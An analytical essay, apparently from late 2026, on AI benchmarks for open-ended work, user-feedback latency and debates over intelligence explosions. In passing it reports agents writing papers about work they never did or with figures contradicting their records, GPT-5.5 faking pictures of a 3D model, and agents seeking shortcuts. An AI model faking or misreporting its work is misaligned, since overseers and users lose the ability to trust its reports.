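Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. They point to a test in which agents tried to do AI research from start to finish. Kapoor's team took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and had an AI system investigate each one and write its own paper. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing power for each paper. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

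They gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, Huxiu reported. The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, caught some of its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, rarely went back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. As results disappointed, it narrowed its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Some other researchers thought that tighter controls around the model would have fixed some of these problems, and Kapoor's team is still improving the system.

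Larger tests give similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 papers following up on research by scientists at American national laboratories. Each scientist had supplied an unpublished idea and a list of conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all its conditions. This is a strict standard, since a paper with an 80% chance of meeting each of ten independent conditions would meet all of them only 11% of the time. A more serious problem is that 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted its own records.

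Fixing that fault may not require users. A developer could penalise every statement in a paper that contradicts the agent's records, and an AI judge or even a program might be able to do the checking. A lack of users also doesn't explain the results of another study. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A computer could measure the improvement, and the agents failed because the task required a new idea. Some of the apparent gap in performance between gradable and open-ended work may therefore come from the difference between familiar and original work.

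Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, gives another reason for open-ended work to fall behind. He sees a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that people find more productive. He argues that agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks models mostly stop improving at writing because people's preferences conflict. If he is right, more ratings would not help much, because a model that has to please both readers who want short, plain answers and readers who want long, lively ones will still have to compromise.

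These tests show that AI systems were still poor at certain open-ended tasks in 2026, but each was a snapshot, so it can't show whether the gap was growing. Hong adds a more recent snapshot. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none of them, including the two that led its capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

### The Remote Labor Index

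The best evidence that AI is improving quickly at open-ended work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that researchers have repeated for more than a year. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. It contains 240 real projects from the freelancing website Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI system's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

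Manus, the best system at the launch, passed 2.5% of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and in July 2026 新智元 reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record rose from 6 projects to about 99 in 13 months.

Better models explain only part of this gain. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety thinks this helped turn larger budgets into better work. Fable 5 also had a limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. An export restriction interrupted its test after 218 projects,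 but even if it had failed all the remaining ones, its rate would have been 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the next-best model.

The test also shows the limits of replacing human graders with AI. AI judges tried by the Center for AI Safety overestimated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and only an evaluator who opened the 3D file could have noticed. A developer that used such a judge as the reward in training would have taught its AI to fake more pictures. Paid evaluators could catch this, however, without needing the animation or the floor plan for themselves.

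These results make it hard to argue that progress on open-ended work has stalled, but they don't show whether it is falling behind. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years on SWE-bench, which is graded automatically. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen by a good part of that amount in just over one year. But percentages on different tests are a poor guide to relative speed, because two skills can seem to diverge even when they follow exactly the same curve.

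Suppose the odds of success rise ninefold every year in both kinds of work, but open-ended work starts two years behind.

| Year | Gradable work | Open-ended work | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 10 |

In the first two years, someone who measured the two would see a growing gap, while someone who measured the rate of improvement would see a single curve. Kapoor and colleagues and Anthropic could therefore both be right about what they have observed so far. They would disagree about whether the gap closes in later years.

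We also don't know how companies trained the models that made these gains. The practice environments for web browsing and financial modelling that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentions in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* may have contributed, as may experts' demonstrations, rubrics, larger base models and users. Anthropic's new terms, which allow it to train on many more of its customers' conversations, took effect the month the Remote Labor Index appeared. Claude's scores then rose steeply, but spending on environments did too, so the timing fits either explanation.

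The kinds of project offer a small clue, since ordinary chats seem unlikely to teach a model much about 3D modelling or audio production, while records of people working with an agent on their own files might. Outsiders could learn more by measuring how much training on gradable tasks improves work the training didn't include. They can't do this for commercial models, because the companies don't publish the training tasks.

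## Measuring how long user feedback takes and what the wait does to the pace of progress

Feedback latency is the time between changing a model and getting a usable sign from users of whether the change was good. It ranges from about an hour to several months, depending mainly on what the developer wants to know.

### From an hour to several months

| What the developer wants to know | Product | Wait |
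|---|---|---|
| How a user reacts to an agent's edit | Cursor's Composer | Up to 1 hour |
| Whether programmers accept a new version's suggestions | Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Whether users object to a new manner | ChatGPT | About 2 days |
| Whether new users stay | Meta AI | 14 days |
| Whether people learn more, or become dependent | Any | Months |

The Composer figure, from Jackson and colleagues, covers only a user's first reaction, while the Tab figure includes the time needed to release the new version and collect enough data for the next training step. The ChatGPT figure runs from the Friday when the flattering GPT-4o update reached all users to the Sunday when OpenAI considered the problem clear. Han and colleagues counted new Meta AI users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day.

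The figure for learning and dependence is an estimate. A study of what pupils learn in a three-month term takes at least three months, and new habits, such as asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, can take longer to notice.

Quick feedback can also be wrong. Users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the GPT-4o update, so the two days were the time it took to correct a mistake that earlier user feedback had encouraged.

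Some of these waits will probably get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often, and users can't judge a result until they see it. But many developers could learn faster than they do. When Cursor described Tab's training in September 2025, it said most other companies gave users a new model only every few months. At those companies, the release schedule causes more delay than waiting for users to respond.

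### What more users can speed up

The wait has three parts:

$$L = d + h + \frac{n}{v}$$

Here *d* is the time needed to release the new version, *h* is the time one user takes to show the outcome, *n* is the number of responses needed from each group in an A/B test, and *v* is the number each group supplies per day. Adding users increases *v*, which shortens only the last part of the wait.

A common rule for the number of responses is

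$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where *p* is the usual rate of the reaction and δ is the smallest change in that rate the developer wants to detect. A test of this size detects a real change of δ about 80% of the time. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. These two standards produce the 16, since 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7.

At Meta AI's rate of one heart per thousand replies, a test comparing two groups needs about 1.6 million replies per group to detect a 10% relative change in that rate, from 0.1% to 0.11%. Detecting a 1% relative change takes about 160 million per group, because a change one-tenth the size needs 100 times as many replies. A service with 100 million replies a day, split between the two groups, could collect enough for the 10% change in 46 minutes and for the 1% change in just over three days. With one million replies a day, the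 10% change would take about three days and the 1% change nearly eleven months.

By this rule, Meta needed about 1.7 million prompts per group to detect the 9.7% rise in hearts from its milder version. With a million, the test had a slightly better than even chance of detecting it. The 28% rise needed about 200,000. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Han and colleagues assigned whole users to each version. Someone who likes giving hearts may give several, so a reliable test needs more prompts than calculated.

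Detecting a change in a common reaction takes far fewer responses. If programmers accept 25% of a tool's suggestions, detecting a 1% relative change in that rate takes about 480,000 suggestions per group. Cursor's Tab handles enough requests that the company could collect that many suggestions within hours, even if only a small share of requests led to one.

Retention is different because *h* is two weeks. Suppose 30% of new users normally stay and the developer wants to detect a 1% relative change. Each group needs about 373,000 new users. If 10,000 join each group a day, the developer needs 37 days to recruit them and another 14 to see whether the last ones stay. With 100 times as many joining each day, recruitment takes less than nine hours, but the developer still has to wait the 14 days.

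### When everything else gets faster

A two-week wait matters little in a project that takes two years, but a lot in one that would otherwise take two days. Computer scientists describe this effect with Amdahl's law. If waiting takes up a share *f* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

Suppose AI makes all the other work 100 times faster. If waiting for user feedback took 1% of the original time, the whole project becomes 50 times faster. If it took 10%, the project becomes 9 times faster, and if it took 30%, only 3 times faster. Even if the other work took no time at all, the speed-ups could not exceed 100, 10 and 3.3 times.

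OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every 73 days, which gives a rough idea of what share of development time might realistically go to waiting for user feedback. If each update had included a separate two-week test of retention, waiting would have taken 19% of the time, and making all the other work 100 times faster would have made the whole process about 5 times faster. With a two-day wait for complaints instead, the same speedup in the other work would have made the whole process about 27 times faster.

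The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applies the law to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems eventually speed up AI research by factors of 250 and then 2,000. A 250-fold speed-up is possible only if the parts that can't go faster take less than 0.4% of the original time, or about a day and a half per year. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, they must take less than four and a half hours per year. The essay argues that AI research involves too many different activities for all of them to speed up that much.

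The forecast had already addressed a version of this objection. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't make it any faster, an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress, because researchers would learn more from each one. Amdahl's law assumes that the project still needs the same amount of waiting, and better choices could reduce that amount. The essay replies that better choices won't get around all of research's many bottlenecks. In a later comment, its author conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones, which assume an AI that is competitive with human experts at nearly everything. That concession matters less for users' reactions, because even an AI that is better than people at every kind of research can't find out any sooner whether someone is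 still using a product after two weeks, although it may need to check less often.

The slow share can also grow or shrink over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which some tasks still require people. If AI gets cheaper to run but takes over those tasks too slowly, the tasks left to people make up a growing part of the effective cost of research and eventually determine the rate of progress. Reacting to a product as a real user is one of these tasks, unless an AI can predict the reaction well enough.

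### A fixed wait and a proportional one

The effect on acceleration depends on whether the wait shrinks along with the rest of the work. For example, suppose the first generation of an AI system takes 90 days to develop and each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before. The table gives the number of days each set of ten generations takes.

| | Generations 1–10 | Generations 11–20 | Generations 21–30 |
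|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 402 | 43 | 5 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 603 | 65 | 7 |
| Each generation waits 14 days for users | 542 | 183 | 145 |

At first the fixed wait slows progress less than the proportional one. The first generation takes 104 days instead of 90, so waiting makes up 13% of it. But from the tenth generation on, the developer spends more time waiting than working. By the twentieth, development takes about 31 hours and the wait is still 14 days, so waiting makes up 92% of the total.

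If every step in this example takes 50% longer, each generation is still 20% shorter than the last, so the acceleration continues. Forethought expects limits on training data to slow progress in this way. With the fixed wait, no generation can take less than 14 days, so the acceleration eventually ends and new generations arrive at an almost steady rate.

### What models of delay predict

Researchers have modelled similar delays in AI development, mostly those from training runs or from research in general. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. It estimates that AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times to double the pace of progress without this delay, and about six times with it, because developers would use one doubling to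 halve the training time instead of making the model more capable. The acceleration would therefore take about 20% longer.

That estimate assumes training runs get shorter gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also used a simple spreadsheet model to consider what happens if AI takes over research suddenly, while runs still last 100 days. In that case, retraining lengthens the time until AI capabilities in the model reach infinity (where the mathematics stops being realistic) from about 5 months to about 16. If runs last 30 days at the start, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it. Forethought describes this as a rough research note.

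Training time can keep falling because better software reduces the computing it requires. In an example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a developer could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to make a two-month run three times shorter while training a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Forethought therefore expects retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one. More efficient software can't shorten a two-week retention test in this way, because developers must wait two weeks to see whether users come back. A retention test is therefore closer to the fixed wait in the illustration, while retraining is closer to the proportional one.

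Several recent models include delays that can't keep shrinking. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers the generation time, which is how long one cycle of AI helping to build better AI takes. For capability to grow without limit by some finite date, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time. In the illustration above, all the generations together would take 450 days with no wait, or 675 days if each took 50% longer. If a 14-day wait were added to each generation, the total time would have no limit.

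Ord also shows that progress can keep accelerating after generation time reaches its minimum, provided each round brings a larger gain than the last. If each 14-day round improves a system by 10%, the system will improve about twelvefold every year. If the gains instead rise from 10% to 11%, 12% and so on, progress will keep accelerating. The table assumes only that generations get shorter, so it doesn't show which of these would happen. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would bring a fixed proportional gain. In that case, progress would speed up while the generation time was falling and then continue at a very fast but steady rate until it neared some limit on capability.

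Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a more explosive result. In their model, improved AI joins the research workforce only after a delay *D*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\big(k\,A(t-D)\big)^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, λ describes how much faster research goes with more labour, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The constants *c* and *k* set the scale. If λ is larger than β and there is no delay, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents this.

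But growth still accelerates. The AI workforce is larger during each wait than during the one before, so it makes more progress each time. With a three-month delay and the illustrative values Li and colleagues use, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had become 10 times better than at the start would be about 100 times better 6.4 months later, and 10,000 times better after another 6.4 months. With a 14-day delay, the logarithm would double about every 30 days.

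The result assumes that every improvement has to wait for the delayed feedback. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems that also have an instant feedback channel. This limits how far the result applies to user feedback, because a developer can improve an AI model at mathematics or code without users and use it for research straight away.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how a delay can replace the speed of research as the main limit. As research gets faster, the rate at which a small extra improvement compounds approaches

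$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

where *R* measures how strongly one improvement feeds into the next and τ is the delay. With *R* = 2 and a delay of 14 days, the rate is about 5% a day, so the improvement's effect doubles every 14 days. Cutting the delay to a week would double the rate. Once the rate is near this limit, speeding up research would add almost nothing.

None of these models uses measurements of how long developers wait for users, and evidence about other delays is also thin. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes could hold back AI progress. They consider training runs the most important such process, but mention that developers could instead repeatedly improve the same model after its initial training. Ord suggests that governments might require leading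 companies to report how long their rounds of training take. Figures on how long developers wait for users would be just as useful for testing whether those waits slow progress.

### Running more tests at once

A developer that can't shorten a two-week test could run many at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that this helps only up to a point, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers are available. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. Even unlimited engineers could not do this in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

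Suppose a developer tests many changes for two weeks and keeps the best one. If the quality of the changes follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical change, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 standard deviations better. Running 100 times as many tests about doubles the gain from each two-week round, but it takes roughly 100 times as many users, since each test needs its own group.

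The developer could do better by combining all the changes that work, but changes can affect one another, as those in OpenAI's April 2025 update may have.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for working in parallel improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, automating research can cause an explosion as quickly as standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster without accelerating indefinitely. One such tool is an accurate simulator, which lets many teams test their ideas without waiting for the real factory. A realistic simulation of users could do the same for an AI developer, but current ones are not realistic enough.

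### Getting around the wait

The simplest way to lose less time waiting for feedback is to do other work in the meantime. Suppose the developer in the illustration builds each version while users try the previous one. Each generation then takes 14 days or its own development time, whichever is longer. The first ten generations take 404 days instead of 542, and the next ten take 140 instead of 183. If the developer can work up to five versions ahead of its feedback, the minimum falls to 2.8 days per generation, and the second ten take 47 days.

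However, a developer who works ahead gets feedback on an old version. If users find a fault after two weeks, the developer may already have built several versions on top of it. OpenAI had this problem with its flattering update, since the version before it was also somewhat sycophantic. The delay would also be a problem for training methods like Tab's, which need reactions to the current version.

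Predicting users' reactions, as Meta does with hearts, avoids some waits. If a developer trusted such a predictor and checked it with a two-week live test only once every ten generations, generations 11 to 20 in the illustration would take 57 days instead of 183. Every ten generations would still require at least 14 days of waiting, a tenth of the original wait.

Prediction seems to work worst for outcomes that take a long time to measure, where it would save the most time. Han and colleagues found that their method also worked for several other reactions, but they warn that very long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict. Early reactions are a poor substitute for measuring retention, since first-day hearts were only weakly linked to it at Meta AI.

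Developers can also put more improvements into each release. If they combine five generations of work that needs no users, they wait 14 days once instead of five times. A larger improvement is easier to measure too. Detecting a 5% relative change in Meta's hearts would take about 6.4 million replies per group, compared with 160 million for a 1% change. But a test of the whole release can't show which changes helped and which did harm. To find out, the developer has to test the changes separately, which may take another two weeks.

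## Judging the claim that an intelligence explosion must wait for deployment

Some writers think an intelligence explosion would have to wait for deployment, because however good AI becomes at research, it will have to work in the economy to learn almost everything else. Others think AI could improve enormously inside a data centre and then need only a few months of data from outside.

The most systematic case for waiting comes from Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, accepts that companies may soon automate AI research. He denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman in every field and could cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized drones or run a Fortune 500 company. His argument has four premises:

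1. AI can't get good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need for that practice.
3. Learning more from each example won't help, because for most tasks the relevant examples don't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply them. AI researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and some of the data comes into being only when people make choices in a market.

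Reed concludes that AI will have to enter most fields before it can master them. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good once people target it. He expects an isolated AI to keep raising its test scores while its ability at the real work lags behind.

### Practice and missing records

Reed supports the first premise by pointing to how uneven AI's skills are. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while losing at tic-tac-toe. Companies also teach new skills one at a time. Reed cites Mechanize's description of an engineer spending a week building a practice environment to fix a single weakness. Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that if companies expected to automate AI research soon and have it work out how to learn on the job, they would hardly need to teach models PowerPoint first.

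The research organisation Forethought defends the opposite conclusion but agrees that skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly. Both sides therefore accept the first premise for today's models. That premise is less certain for an AI with a better way of learning, which might need far less practice.

Reed illustrates the problem of missing data by asking how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. Programmers put their actual code online, but for most jobs the internet has only descriptions, commentary and advice. Claude can write convincing strategy tips for the card game Dominion without being much good at playing it. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency lets AI learn a skill from less data, but it doesn't help if no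 data on that skill exists.

This is the strongest part of Reed's argument, but it calls for records of people working, and a company can pay for those, as OpenAI reportedly did with its investment bankers. Reed allows that an AI company could even build factories and have the workers wear cameras, though he counts this as involvement in the economy. It would be slow and expensive, but nobody would have to use the AI during the recording, so the company could collect the records before deploying anything.

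### Opinions, records and experiments

Writers on both sides use "real-world data" for at least three kinds of information, which come from different places.

| Information | Example | Can a company get it before release? | Premise that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Whether diners return to a restaurant run by AI | Only from staff and testers | The market half of premise 4 |
| Records of work | A recording of a banker building a spreadsheet | Yes, by paying people | Premises 2 and 3 |
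| Results of physical experiments | Whether a prototype drone crashes | Yes, with equipment and time | The half of premise 4 about judging success |

Reed's own examples need different kinds of feedback. A cure for Alzheimer's depends on laboratory work and clinical trials, which no number of chatbot ratings could replace. A drone needs test flights, though Reed thinks its designer would also need advice from soldiers at the front. Running a large company depends much more on what customers do.

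For user feedback, Reed borrows an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they value by what they buy and use, and that information doesn't exist until they make those choices, so even a clever AI can't find it beforehand. The argument works well for new products, since people may not know whether they want something until they try it. It applies less to bookkeeping or bridge design, where an expert can usually tell good work from bad.

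Reed also cites METR's study of maintainers. It supports his warning about test scores, but METR paid for the maintainers' verdicts and didn't have to deploy anything.

His best reason for continued deployment is in a footnote, credited to the researcher Herbie Bradley. As AI takes over some tasks, people and companies change how they work, and the next tasks to automate may be ones that nobody did before. Old recordings of work would then go out of date, and an AI developer would have to see how people were using its latest AI to know what to teach the next one.

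Both sides mostly agree about physical experiments. As Transformer points out in its account of the dispute, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. That would delay a benefit of advanced AI by decades, but it would not stop AI from getting better at AI research in the meantime.

Deployment also brings in money, and Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives this as one reason to think people underestimate deployment's importance. A software intelligence explosion needs less new money than ordinary progress, because it happens without more chips, but the developer still has to pay for electricity and staff.

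### A field that supplies its own feedback

In Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson replied to arguments like Reed's. He expects three phases. First, companies continue to scale up training until AI matches people at AI research. Second, there is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly gets better at AI research inside a data centre, and perhaps much more slowly at other work. Third, after the explosion, AI learns thousands of other jobs from data specific to each one.

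Reed's conclusion is about those other jobs. Even if he is right about all of them, AI could still improve rapidly at AI research before it learns to run a restaurant.

AI research is unusual because the developer can check many results itself. Suppose an AI proposes a new way of training. It trains one small model with the change and one without, then compares them on text that neither has seen. The usual measure is the pretraining loss,

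$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where *p_i* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. If the change lowers the loss from 2.08 to 1.95, then *e^L*, known as perplexity, falls from 8 to 7. The first model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and the second as if it were choosing among seven. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They can measure it without users.

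The company can use its own research to teach an AI the research skills that a program can't score. Forethought describes this as unfettered access to the setting where the AI will work. If an AI keeps designing bad experiments, the staff can see what went wrong, write tests and rubrics for that weakness, and build an environment where the AI can practise. Other AIs can produce good demonstrations by thinking for a long time. Employees who use the AI in their own research still provide user feedback, but the company can get it the same day without releasing anything.

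Reed partly agrees. In another footnote, he exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work from the argument, because Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

He went further in an interview with Transformer, arguing that the need for data would slow AI research itself. Research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computer clusters and making the chips for them. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt to use it would fail, and such problems would add several years to the process.

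The TSMC example doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. Reed's point is more convincing for research taste, the ability to choose which ideas are worth pursuing. A laboratory can record thousands of coding sessions a week, but its leaders make only a few major research decisions a year, and each may take months to produce results. More users would not provide more examples of these decisions.

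Davidson concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase, before any explosion starts. There is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research taste. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of a very complicated job. But all of that is data about research, which a company can collect from its own staff.

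### Friction that has little to do with users

Lambert expects AI to help build its successors without setting off an intelligence explosion, and his reasons mostly don't involve deployment. An explosion requires AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to lose no efficiency. He expects losses to build up and progress to be closer to linear than exponential, which he calls "lossy self-improvement".

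Adding more AI agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher with three or four agents gets a lot more done, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI managers might come up with the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to struggle too, partly because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Company politics also limits the gains. Most gains from AI so far have come from work that costs less than $1 million a day, and executives are unlikely to let AI decide alone how to spend billions of dollars' worth of computing.

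Lambert's remaining friction, the gap between better scores and more useful models, does involve users to some extent. In his earlier essay, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he describes how a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples, used in his work on Tülu 3, unexpectedly also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising one score. He also doubts that AI supervisors could have noticed the change in manner that made GPT-4o so flattering.

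A company would need users to judge a model's manner, but would need them much less to judge whether the model had become a better AI researcher, which is the improvement that drives an intelligence explosion. Tülu's gain in mathematics, for instance, showed up on ordinary tests.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included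 models from other developers.

METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, that help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

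METR's published figures don't show whether the gains needed users. Anthropic had customers the whole time, and its new terms on training with their chats took effect in October 2025, the month METR's faster period begins. The speed-up sets only a loose limit on how much time went into waiting for users. By Amdahl's law, AI's help could not have raised the pace to 1.7 times what it was if work that AI can't speed up had taken more than about 58% of the original time. Waiting for users could have made up much of that 58%.

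Other estimates of AI's help measure researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, assuming the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said AI tools had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. None of these figures isolates the effect of what the models learned from users.

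Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Google has far more users than Anthropic, so the contrast between them doesn't support the idea that more users lead to faster acceleration. But this compares only two companies, and Google's finding doesn't show whether user feedback was limiting its progress.

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, not just more computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

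This supports the part of Davidson's case that relies on software, but it doesn't show how much users contributed. Researchers often count any gain that doesn't come from more computing as algorithmic, even if it comes from better training data. Reed cites two analysts, Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the improvement to data quality, and Davidson finds it quite plausible that data accounts for a large fraction. Users, experts and other AI models could all have supplied some of that data.

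AI is much less impressive when it has to do the research alone. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a test by Scale AI, with 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. An agent might have to choose training data, design a model or make one cheaper to run. It starts with a method that already works and has up to 12 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, to improve it. A hidden test then gives the score

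$$100 \times \frac{x - b}{m - b}$$

where *x* is the agent's result, *b* is the result of the starting method and *m* is the best result possible in theory. If the starting method solves 11% of a set of problems and the agent's method solves 74%, the agent scores 100 × 63/89, or 71.

The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2. The theoretical best may be out of anyone's reach, so these scores don't mean that AI can do 30% of a researcher's job. Scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 24.9.

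Yi and Gosai conclude that AI can't yet improve itself recursively. The agents they tested often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. A lack of user feedback during the test didn't cause these failures, because the agents could run a program to check their work as often as they liked and no part of the scoring depended on users. The agents may have had too little practice at research beforehand, as Davidson's concession would suggest.

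### Running out of human examples

Once AI goes beyond what people know about AI research, it will have less material to learn from. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If AI invents something equally important, people will not yet have written that material. AI might then match people at the old methods but do worse than them at the new ones it has just discovered. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

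When a new method has few examples to learn from, AI can write millions of examples of the method in use, or get better at learning from a few. Both take time and computing power, and examples written by AI are often less effective than ones written by people. Releasing the model wouldn't help much, because its users wouldn't understand the new method either.

Davidson would be surprised if this tax, together with the difficulty of raising data quality above that of human experts, made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He expects both to slow every step by roughly the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate.

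The limit of a factor of two is Davidson's judgment, with no detailed calculation behind it. There is also a way in which data could do more damage than he expects. Forecasts of an explosion often depend on a number, *r*, which he explains in a later article, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

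If *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI research brings the next one sooner, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and the intelligence explosion dies out.

If efficiency triples every year while research inputs double, *r* is ln 3/ln 2, or 1.58. If more than about 37% of that growth in efficiency came from experts' demonstrations and other human data that AI couldn't replace, *r* would fall below 1 and there would be no explosion. Davidson expects AI to replace this data but to need more resources to do so, which would slow every step without changing *r*. Neither side has figures to show which is right. User feedback affects the answer only if it was an important part of the human data.

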